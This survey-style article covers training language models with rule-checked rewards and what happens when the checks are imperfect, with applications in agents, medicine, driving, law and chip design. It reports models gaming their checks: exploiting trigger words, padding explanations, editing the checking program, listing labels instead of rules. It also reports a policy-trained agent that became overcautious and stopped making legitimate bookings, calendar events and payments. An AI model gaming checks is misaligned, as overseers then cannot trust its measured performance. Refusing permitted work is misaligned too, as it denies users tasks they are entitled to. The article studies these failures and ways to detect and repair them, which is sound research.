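GRPO, the usual training algorithm, compares each answer with the average of its group. If a share p of the answers is right, that average is FPR + Jp. Before the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

right answers: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong answers: FPR − (FPR + Jp) = −Jp

With a perfect check, J is 1 and the advantages are 1 − p and −p. Errors therefore shrink both advantages by the same factor without changing their signs, as long as J is positive. If a check accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7, and the model learns to answer correctly at roughly 70% of the speed it would with a perfect check. At J = 0 the check is no better than chance, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

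Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same factor and explicitly assume that the chance of a verifier error can depend on whether the answer is right but on nothing else about it.

J is also useful for comparing checkers that err in different directions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50.

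Experiments with artificial noise mostly agree with the theory. Lv and colleagues, whose results appear in the same survey, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when it trained without noise. When they flipped half the rewards, which reduces J to 0, the model learned nothing.

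There are exceptions. A Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, even though J was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives did more damage than false negatives in coding experiments at the same J. Most developers also stop training after a fixed number of steps, so a model that learns more slowly may end up worse.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A model cannot attract more random errors by changing what it writes. If an error depends on the answer, however, training can teach the model to produce whatever triggers it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two small models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, with a check that they had spoiled in one way at a time:

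| How they spoiled the check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Random errors | The model usually learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate |
| It rejected right answers in a common maths format | The model changed format, then learned normally |
| It accepted wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy rose, then stalled below its normal level |
| It accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled |
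| It accepted any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Both words guaranteed a reward, but they affected the model's answers differently. A model that opened with "Certainly" could still do the sum as before. Once every answer contained the word, all of them earned the same reward and the model stopped improving. With "python", the model wrote code it had no way to run and then made up the result. Each time this earned a reward, the model did less real arithmetic.

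The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. With "python", the check wrongly accepted very few answers at first because the model rarely used the word. Egashira and colleagues also found that a check whose errors lay mostly on one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while a check with a higher error rate but errors on both sides caused only a plateau. A trigger that worked just half the time had no such effect, because answers that contained it earned too little extra reward.

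A check can fail in the same way even when nobody has corrupted it. Helff and colleagues (2026, covered by Gupta and Joshi) trained models to find the general rule behind a set of labelled examples. The check was a deterministic program that tested only whether the response gave the right labels. Trained models often listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, in one case on 74% of the hard tasks. From about training step 250, the measured reward kept rising while the true reward stalled.

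The worst results come from set-ups in which the model can alter the checking program. In one such experiment, by Wu and Tang, a small model ended up altering the program in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

### An exact check of the wrong property

In most applications nobody can compute the true reward for every output, so a researcher cannot see exactly when the measured reward diverges from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) builds a setting where this is possible, using policy gates, the executable rules that allow or block an agent's requests. Each gate checks ten facts about a request, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. These facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of facts that settles a decision.

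The model's task was to explain a gate's decision by citing the facts behind it. If a shop's gate blocks all requests on frozen accounts, the right explanation is that the account is frozen. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited facts that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also takes off points for a wrong decision or an overlong answer.

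One of the faulty rewards checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. A program can do this perfectly, but an explanation that cites everything always passes. In one late example, the model cited eight facts when only three mattered. If the eight included all three, precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, so F1 was 0.55, while the faulty reward gave full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps on each reward and tested it on 96 decisions by gates it had not seen. It scored 0.731 on the true reward beforehand. Where there are two scores below, they come from two runs:

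| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the cited facts are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| The true reward for a gate with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model that identifies the cited facts | 0.865 |
| The true reward, with 5% of facts misread at random | 0.821 |
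| The true reward, with 15% of facts misread at random | 0.678, 0.648 |

In the first run that rewarded sufficient facts, the measured reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A developer who watched only the measured reward would have thought the training had succeeded. Training on the true reward gave an average final score of 0.871.

The reward for a right decision failed because the model already stated the right decision almost every time. Its answers therefore all received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps taught it nothing. Random misreading did more damage here than one might expect from the experiments with flipped rewards, because with ten facts, a 15% error rate on each one corrupts about 80% of the answers.

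The language-model judge did much less harm than two programs that checked the wrong property without error. It ranked most explanations in the right order, and GRPO depends mostly on the ranking. The result shows that an exact verdict does not protect against exploitation when the specification leaves out something the trained model can exploit. It comes from a single run with one judge, so it does not show that judges are safe in general.

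The damage was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software and a second model. In the original runs, rewarding sufficient facts did worse than training on the true reward by 0.218. In ten later comparisons, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096. Rewarding sufficient facts did worse in all ten, and by clearly more than chance in seven, so the direction of the effect is fairly reliable.

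### Leaky tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment with ordinary tests that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compares two ways of training the same small coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP. One version earned its rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate set of roughly 100 tests per task. The training was otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each version. The researcher registered the plan in advance, including a maximum acceptable accuracy loss of 1.5 percentage points.

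The original tests gave plenty of reward to wrong code. On tasks with leaky tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, and the model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward overall. (The larger set has faults of its own. A close audit found that only about half of the programs it rejected were really wrong.)

Yet on 292 tasks kept out of training, the model trained on the larger set was only 0.20 points more accurate, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Two other model families gave similar results.

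The wrong programs seem to have come from the original model. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake on most of the tasks that leaked persistently, and wrong programs' share of the rewards did not grow during training, even in a later run of 800 steps. On the task that leaked most, the audit found 55 wrong programs, all different. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* draws a suitably narrow conclusion, since its models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit the leaks.

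### Why these results are compatible

The experiments differ in whether a single habit works on every task. Opening with "Certainly" worked for every sum, and citing extra facts worked for every gate. But the MBPP tests missed different errors on each task, so a program that wrongly passed one task's tests gave the model little it could use on the next.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose this as a reason earlier studies disagree, and test it on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so the false positive rate was the same in every run. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all the problems shared one.

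Suppose the shared wrong answer is 97. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, accepting 97 on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on all of them, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. If only one of the 64 problems accepts 97, training on the other 63 makes that answer less likely, but if all 64 accept it, no part of the training discourages it.

The results fit this account. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each problem had its own wrong answer, and 16.0% were wrong when all problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own set of weights, it made almost no difference whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

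The model had only about 100,000 parameters, though, and the runs with a fully shared error varied a lot. Whether the hacking rose above its starting level also depended on the size of the training steps. The idea explains the other experiments well, but nobody has tested it directly on a large language model.

Most of the other evidence is narrow too. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, 44 of which used Qwen. They found no training studies of agents that carry out long tasks, where a check can miss far more.

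### Effects beyond the training task

According to Rajan, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to exploit their checks (reward hacking) in real coding environments also misbehaved more broadly. If so, a developer cannot treat a loophole in a coding test as only a coding problem.

Not every wrongly rewarded output carries this risk. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that its wrong programs look like honest attempts, and that the spread to other misbehaviour seems to depend on the model learning a form of cheating. A program that special-cases a test's inputs would therefore be more worrying than one with an ordinary bug, even if both earned the same reward. But the paper's experiment did not test for misbehaviour outside coding.

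A model's ability is also harder to measure when the model exploits the checks. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated.

### Repairing the check before training

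Fuzzing means feeding a program many odd or faulty inputs to find where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. A program takes correct answers, introduces various errors into them, and records which of the altered answers the verifier still accepts.

Ray wrote verifiers with realistic mistakes, and they accepted 83% of the wrong answers in maths, 87% in tool calls and 56% in code. Stricter versions accepted none of those answers. For maths, most of the improvement came from requiring a clearly marked final answer. For tool calls, the largest improvement came from checking the values in the call, not just whether the required fields were present.

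These figures show that fuzzing can find known kinds of mistake, because the mistakes were inserted on purpose. An open-source maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases. Those 10 were all of one kind, and people could reasonably disagree about whether they count as wrong. A stricter alternative accepted none of them but could read only 76% of the answers, down from 90%. Ray also showed that simple search programs quickly found and exploited the faulty verifiers, but did not train a language model on either kind of verifier.

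Tests added to close loopholes in code checks can themselves be wrong. When Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block known loopholes, 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. Running each new test on the correct fix catches this mistake but doesn't show whether the test blocks the loophole. A model used to judge that was often wrong. It classified seven tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. Each test therefore needs to be run on both fixes to confirm that it accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one. With that requirement, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

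Even a large repair effort leaves loopholes. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan then found loopholes in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

An audit before training can show where repairs would help most. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* uses 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measures what share pass the original tests but fail the larger set. That share predicted which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded code.

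Such an audit covers only what the untrained model already does. It would have missed most of the danger from the word "python", which the model seldom used at first. Arunkumar and colleagues avoid this by writing the test cases themselves, including padded and evasive explanations, and measuring how often the reward scores the worse of two explanations higher. The reward that required only sufficient facts did so in 20.8% of pairs. Together with any tendency to score too high, this rate predicted fairly well what kind of harm each reward would do. But somebody had to think of padding in advance, and the method needs a program that can compute the true score, which few developers have.

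### Correcting the reward during training

If a developer knows a check's error rates, arithmetic can undo random errors. Cai and colleagues replace each reward r with

(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, the correction sets the reward for a pass to 1.29 and for a failure to −0.14. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0. The model then learns at full speed again, though from noisier rewards. The correction has to come after GRPO compares the answers in a group, because that comparison would otherwise cancel it.

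Cai and colleagues also offer a version that needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in an experiment where the check rejected right answers because of their format. With the errors of real checkers, it gained only 1 to 3 points. Neither version has been tested on false positives that a model can learn to trigger, where the error rate would change during training.

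*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that training records alone cannot reveal that change. The proof compares two worlds in which a check gives identical verdicts, but every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, so it leaves the same records in both worlds, and no program that reads only those records can tell which world it is in. The proof does not rule out that a reader who knows the subject could tell, because that reader has information the check did not supply.

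The proposed remedy is to have someone determine which answers in a sample of the accepted ones are correct. The method then makes the wrong ones less likely, while adjusting each step so that the overall acceptance rate keeps rising as before. If just as many answers pass and fewer of those are wrong, more of them must be right.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed the check but 2.2% were right. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of right answers to 97.2%, and auditing one in four raised it to 95.2%.

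The recovery is striking, but the task had one simple shortcut, which an audit of a quarter of the accepted answers would reveal many times. An audit that large would be expensive for medical advice or large software projects, and it might still miss rare errors. The theory also assumes that the check never rejects a right answer.

Periodically replacing the check with a trusted one is less effective. According to the survey, in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect check on every tenth step was enough that a run that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger.

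### Checks that training never used

A held-out check, which plays no part in training, can show that a model has learned a trick, though it cannot prevent this. It also measures the finished model, which none of the earlier estimates do. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen answers that passed the training check and find no errors, the 3/n rule puts the share of wrong answers among those that pass at no more than about 1%, however the model learned to produce them. Further training would require a new sample, as with the aircraft detector.

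A second checking program costs less than expert review, but it helps only if it can reject outputs that the first one accepts. If two sets of unit tests omit the same kind of input, neither will detect that a program mishandles it.

Combining a held-out check's results into one score can also hide a problem. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the model that had learned to cite too many facts on real access policies from public sources. It had the highest overall score of any version, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the true reward, so a developer who looked only at that score would have picked the hacked model. The model was still padding its explanations, and its precision was tied for the lowest. But it missed almost nothing that mattered, and on these policies that raised the combined score more than the padding lowered it.

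Using a held-out check to choose between models gradually weakens it as evidence. A developer who trains fifty versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score will tend to keep one that benefits from the check's mistakes. The chosen version then needs testing on a check that played no part in the choice.

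## What rule-checked rewards have achieved in regulated work

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether the output is what the user wants, such as the right number or working code. In banking, medicine and driving, a program can usually check only part of the job, so studies have to show both that training raised the score and that the score reflects what the job requires.

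### Agents trained on written policies

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) trained an agent on the same rules that would later restrict it. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated bank accounts, travel bookings and office files. There it faced prompt injection attacks, which are planted instructions such as a line in a document telling the agent to send money to a stranger.

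Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each area and used a compiler to turn it into a policy gate. The rules included these:

- In banking, the agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history.
- In travel, it may book only hotels, restaurants and car-hire companies that the user has named.
- In office work, it may share or delete only files that the user has named.

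The gate records where each piece of text came from, so a planted instruction never counts as the user's own words.

The model, Qwen3-8B, attempted the training tasks repeatedly, and the gate marked every action it would have blocked. Yu then trained the model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate 158 runs that completed the task without breaking a rule. The second used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Each of the 113 pairs contained a compliant, successful run and a rule-breaking run on the same task, with the latter cut off just after the forbidden action. This is simpler than RLVR because the gate's verdicts select the training examples and the model never trains on a numerical reward.

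To isolate the effect of the rules, Yu also tried other kinds of bad example. With the gate switched off, the results on tasks kept out of training were:

| Training | Tasks completed | Runs that broke a rule | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 37.2% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of compliant successes | 40.2% | 28.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then bad examples that broke a rule | 39.9% | 10.3% | 0.5% |
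| Imitation, then bad examples that fell for an attack | 40.2% | 22.0% | 0.4% |
| Imitation, then bad examples that failed for any reason | 45.1% | 20.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then bad examples that failed without breaking a rule | 41.0% | 31.9% | 6.5% |

The last row is good evidence that the model learned something from the rules themselves. When trained by the same method but without rule-breaking examples, it broke rules about three times as often. In one run, just 28 pairs from the gate reduced violations from 29.5% to 17.3%. However, the more compliant model completed about five percentage points fewer tasks than a model trained on failures of any kind.

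The gate both chose the training examples and counted the violations afterwards, so the fall in successful attacks, which AgentDojo's own program measures, is more independent evidence than the fall in violations. Some of the learning carried over to new rules. After the model was trained only on banking and travel, its violations in office work fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, although the areas share some tools and conditions.

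### Legitimate actions the rules blocked

The averages hide a large loss in travel. In one training run, the results in each area were:

| Area | Tasks completed, before and after | Runs that broke a rule, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 40.0% → 40.0% | 37.8% → 0% |
| Travel | 33.3% → 16.7% | 45.2% → 0% |
| Office work | 34.8% → 46.0% | 34.8% → 14.1% |

Two of the travel tasks required the agent to create a calendar event. The untrained model completed these tasks in 9 of 14 runs, and the trained model in none, because it no longer created any calendar events. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs after training, although some of the payments before training came from attacks that the rules had missed. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, completed 48.6% of all tasks before training and 38.0% after.

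In a separate test on airline customer service, an agent trained on similar pairs changed no bookings in 60 simulations. It broke no rules and passed 31.7% of the simulations, because some tasks needed no change. It had passed 40.0% before this stage of training.

Some of the rules were also wrong:

- A user asked the agent to "add an event", and the gate blocked it because "add" was not on its list of words that count as a request.
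- The agent tried to pay a bill using the account number printed on it, and the gate blocked the payment because the user had not typed that number.
- In three office tasks, the user asked for a calendar event or a shared file without spelling out its title, participants or file number, and the gate blocked the action.

The gate marked 71 successful training runs as breaking a rule, but 26 of them involved legitimate actions of this sort, so the model never had the chance to imitate them. The rules could also be too loose. One attack created a calendar event even with the gate on, because the rule required only that the user had asked for some change.

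Yu recommends running the untrained model before training, replaying its actions through the gate, and looking for requested actions that the gate blocks. This check takes little compute and found the faults above, but Yu trained without correcting the rules, so a repeat with corrected rules might produce better results in travel.

Yu also recommends keeping the gate after training. With the gate on, the untrained model completed 32.2% of tasks and the trained model completed 36.0%. The gate intervened in 8.8% of the trained model's runs, compared with 39.2% of the untrained model's. This is a practical benefit for a company that already has a gate, though all the evidence comes from simulated accounts.

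### Medical exams

In *Med-RLVR*, an early medical study of rule-checked rewards, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical licensing exams. The model received a reward of 1 for choosing the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

One question describes a pregnant woman with a urinary infection and offers five drugs and "None of the above" as answers. The right answer is E, nitrofurantoin, and a random guess would earn the full reward one time in six.

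Zhang and colleagues compared this model with one trained on the same questions and answers by supervised fine-tuning. The two did about equally well on new MedQA questions, but the model trained with exact rewards scored about 8 points higher on 818 health questions from a different collection.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the supervised model had learned to answer immediately, while the model trained with the exact reward could reason first. Part of the 8-point difference may therefore come from the chance to reason. Larger models in the base model's family, Qwen2.5, have also improved at maths even with random rewards, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a run with random rewards.

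The model also learned the shortcut of stating its answer at the start of its "thinking" and then justifying it. When Zhang and colleagues penalised this, it learned other ways to give the answer early. This hardly matters for an exam score, but a doctor who reads the reasoning to check the advice might be reading a justification that the model wrote after choosing its answer.

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 if the model gave no reasoning before its answer. Later work still compared answers with a reference answer but changed the questions. For *Lingshu* (2025), researchers chose 100,000 medical examples, many with images. They rewrote some multiple-choice questions as open ones and limited yes-or-no questions to 5% of the total, which made guesses less likely to be rewarded. *InfiMed2*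 (2026) also uses questions about medical images, and bases nine-tenths of the reward on accuracy and one-tenth on format.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, describes rewards that score the claims in an answer separately. Such rewards would help, for example, with a radiology report that names the right disease but the wrong lung, although someone still has to supply the correct claims.

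None of these changes tests whether a model would ask for the right information. An exam question usually includes the facts needed to answer it, whereas a doctor often has to find them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) argues that the right choice of drug may depend on whether the agent first checked the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines. An agent that skipped those checks could still name the right drug and earn the full reward.

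Higher exam scores also do not establish that patients would benefit, because better answers help patients only if they fit the real case and doctors notice and act on them. Testing for that benefit would require a trial comparing patients whose doctors used the model with similar patients whose doctors did not. Zhang and colleagues measured only exam answers, and they acknowledge that multiple-choice questions do not capture the complexity of practical medicine.

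### Clinical calculations

Medical calculators suit exact checks better than exam questions do because each follows a published formula or points table. Doctors use them to estimate things like kidney function or the severity of pneumonia. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a program that generates practice cases for more than 700 such calculations. It picks values for a fictional patient, writes a description that includes them and calculates the answer. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a tolerance of 1% for formulas.

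After training on about 10,000 cases, Qwen2.5-32B improved from 25.4% to 40.8% on the researchers' own test. A much larger Qwen model without this training scored 31.1%. The gain is substantial, but the trained model still got almost three in five calculations wrong.

The smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved much less:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own calculations | 13.1% | 15.6% |
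| MedCalc-Bench, an earlier test based on patient notes | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| AIME 2024, a maths contest | 16.7% | 20.0% |

On AIME 2024, a maths contest with 30 problems, the model solved six problems instead of five. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign of better general reasoning, but a gain of one problem could be chance, and the model's training had also included 17,000 maths problems. The gain on MedCalc-Bench, about 19 of 1,047 cases, could be chance too.

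The same program generated the training cases and the main test, although people checked the test cases afterwards. The program's descriptions list the patient's values in order, without the repetition and irrelevant detail of real notes. The test therefore covers the calculation much better than it covers finding the right numbers in a patient's record.

MedCalc-Bench uses real patient notes with the names removed, but many of its answers are wrong. To produce the answers, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note and scripts computed the scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used several copies of a newer model to recompute the answers independently. It estimated that at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Doctors then worked out 50 of the cases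 on which the old and new answers disagreed most. The new answers matched the doctors' in 74% of these cases and the old ones in 20%.

Ye and colleagues also trained one model on the old answers and another on the new ones. The second scored 13.5 points higher on cases that doctors had labelled. The gap may be different on ordinary cases, because the doctors had concentrated on those with the largest disagreements, but training a model against a wrong answer key clearly harms it.

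Some faults were in the calculators' code. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found and fixed more than 20 of them. One calculator gave no points for liver disease to patients who had it, because a programmer had misspelled "liver_disease" as "liver_diease".

Krohn-Grimberghe then tried giving models the formula instead of training them. With the formula in the prompt, one model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 cases, and a second model's rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on 275 of them. The best published result from training with exact rewards was about 74%. These scores come from different versions of the test, and the models could run Python code, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty was remembering formulas. A hospital can avoid that problem by having the model find the patient's values and an ordinary calculator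 do the arithmetic.

Developers can combine several medical checks. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, describes a preliminary 500-step training run that used equal parts exam questions, case reports and calculations. Clinical guidelines could supply further rules. Mao and colleagues mention work that trains models to follow radiologists' criteria for when a scan is appropriate. Following such criteria would not show that patients did better, and neither Mao and colleagues nor Krohn-Grimberghe measured patient outcomes.

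### Driving

A driving simulator stores the exact position of every vehicle, so a program can easily check for collisions and lane departures. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, reports that the most common rewards include speed control and penalties for collisions and for straying from the lane centre.

These checks need balancing against one another. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that penalising only collisions taught a simulated car to avoid them but made it too conservative. The researchers added rewards for driving fast and using the designated fast lane. Yu's agent similarly stopped creating calendar events because the check penalised harmful actions and gave too little credit for useful ones.

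Rewards for obeying traffic rules have also been hard to design. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a car earned a reward for stopping correctly at red lights and pedestrian crossings, received a large penalty for failing to stop, and lost points for stopping unnecessarily. Adjusting the reward according to distance did not make the car obey consistently, so the researchers added a "virtual leader", an imaginary vehicle for the car to stop behind.

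A newer approach starts with a vision-language-action model, which turns images and text into driving actions. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), a program gives the planned action +1 for each traffic rule it satisfies, −1 for each rule it breaks, and 0 for each rule that does not apply. The reward is the average score over the rules that apply, plus a small bonus for the share satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from the example driving.

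As with the checklist for prescriptions, averaging can hide a dangerous mistake. A car that obeys three of four rules scores (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, whether it runs a red light or goes slightly over the speed limit.

There is much less evidence from real roads. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) credits Kendall and colleagues with the first successful use of deep reinforcement learning in real-world driving. Their car learned to follow a lane using one camera, which is still far from dealing with junctions, pedestrians and other drivers.

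According to the same survey, reinforcement learning for driving needs millions of interactions, so it relies heavily on simulation, which leaves a gap between simulated and real driving. The checks also become less reliable on the road, because they depend on what the car's sensors detect.

### Finance, tax and law

Some financial rules are mathematically exact. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date. The right to buy at £100 can never be worth less than the right to buy the same share at £110. If the £100 option costs £5 and the £110 option costs £6, a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep £1 with no risk of loss. Economists call this arbitrage, and a program can check a set of option prices for it.

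*Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies penalties for breaking such rules. (The "laws" in its title are mathematical, not legal.) Although the check was deterministic, the agent could still earn reward by exploiting systematic errors in the model of the market, a behavior the study calls "ghost arbitrage". The study concludes that penalties from an exact check were not enough by themselves, and suggests forcing the market model to obey the rules.

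*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a training method for law but does not test it. A language model would translate statutes into an extended version of Catala, a programming language for legal rules, and a small program would check the translation. The model would earn full reward if the translation's parts fitted together and it passed a set of test cases, partial reward if the parts fitted together but it failed the tests, and no reward if the parts did not fit together.

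Deadlines are Heydari and Leowald's clearest example. If a letter that starts a one-month period under German law arrives on 31 January 2026, the period would end on 31 February, which does not exist, so the law moves the end to 28 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline becomes Monday 2 March. A program can apply these rules exactly, and mistakes are expensive. They cite an American insurer's figures in which missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims.

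They argue that nobody can game such a reward "in the relevant sense", because the checker never rewards anything it cannot certify. But they accept that the translation might encode the wrong rule. One check they propose requires that no deadline fall before the event that starts the period. A program that wrongly added a week to every deadline would pass this check. Test cases from legal commentaries would catch that mistake, though they might miss an error in a rare combination of rules.

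The evidence on tax is also about translation. Heydari and Leowald cite a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, but a program with valid syntax can still compute the wrong tax. Formalising law in Catala has helped reveal a bug in the software France used to calculate family benefits, but that work did not involve training a model on exact rewards.

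Much of law depends on judgement. For example, US courts consider five factors when deciding whether an activity affects trade between states enough for the Constitution to let Congress regulate it. The proposed checker could confirm that an argument discusses all five in the right order, but it could not determine whether growing a plant at home is "economic in nature", one of the five. Heydari and Leowald reply that each court decision settles more of these questions. This helps with cases like earlier ones, but a lawyer still has to decide whether a new case is similar enough.

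### Chip design

Chip design is probably the best match for exact rewards outside mathematics and ordinary programming. Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog and already use programs to test the description before manufacture. Regulators do not license circuit designs as they do medicines, but chips control brakes and medical devices, where a design fault can injure people.

*ChipSeek* (2025) uses these tools as a ladder of rewards for a language model that writes Verilog:

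1. A program checks that the response has the required format.
2. A compiler checks that the code is valid.
3. Design software checks that it can turn the code into a physical circuit.
4. A simulator runs the design on test cases, and the design must pass all of them.
5. The software compares its power use, delay and area with those of a reference design.

A design earns a reward at one step only if it passed the step before. The reward for power is the reference design's power use divided by the new design's. If the reference uses 10 milliwatts and the new design uses 8, the reward is 10/8, or 1.25. Without step 4, a model could earn a high reward with a tiny circuit that uses almost no power and does nothing useful.

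Other systems use similar checks. *VeriReason* (2025) combines tests of the design's behaviour with checks of its syntax and structure. *RTL-Interact* (2026) lets the model run the design tools before it submits an answer, and gives no reward if the final design is wrong.

Tests are often missing from the training data, so *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) feeds random inputs to the new design and a reference design and compares their signals. Random inputs can miss rare faults, such as the one in Intel's Pentium processor. The comparison also assumes that the reference is correct. A formal tool could compare the two designs on every input, though this takes much longer for large circuits.

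The checking software can also have faults. Before training begins, *SiliconGym* (2026) tests whether its checks accept the right designs and are properly isolated. Yu recommends the same precaution for policy gates.

Manufacturers can also run a full set of formal and physical tests on a finished chip design, whichever model wrote it. Surgeons and drivers have no comparable way to test an AI system's advice before acting on it, which is a large part of why exact rewards look more promising for chips than for medicine or driving.

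### Approvals and deployments

None of these studies reports that a regulator approved a system trained on rule-checked rewards, or that anyone put one into regular service. This is only weak evidence that no such system exists, because companies often keep their training methods private and research papers rarely cover a product's approval process.

| Sector | Rule checked | Gain or main finding | Approved or deployed? |
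|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, travel and office agents | Each action complies with a written policy | Violations fell from 37.2% to 10.3%; tasks completed rose from 35.5% to 39.9% overall but halved in travel | None reported in the study |
| Medical exams | The answer matches the key | About 8 points better than supervised training on unfamiliar questions, and no better on familiar ones | None reported in the study |
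| Clinical calculations | The answer matches a computed value, within 1% for formulas | Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 40.8% on generated cases | None reported in the study |
| Driving | No collisions, correct lane, traffic rules obeyed | Lane following on a real road; adjusting rewards did not ensure that a car obeyed traffic rules | Road test only; no approval or regular service reported |
| Finance | Option prices allow no arbitrage | Penalties alone were not enough | None reported in the study |
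| Tax and law | A formal version of the law passes its tests | None measured, since nobody has trained the proposed system | None reported in the study |
| Chip design | The design compiles, passes its tests and compares well on power, delay and area | The reward favours efficient designs only if they work | None reported in the studies |

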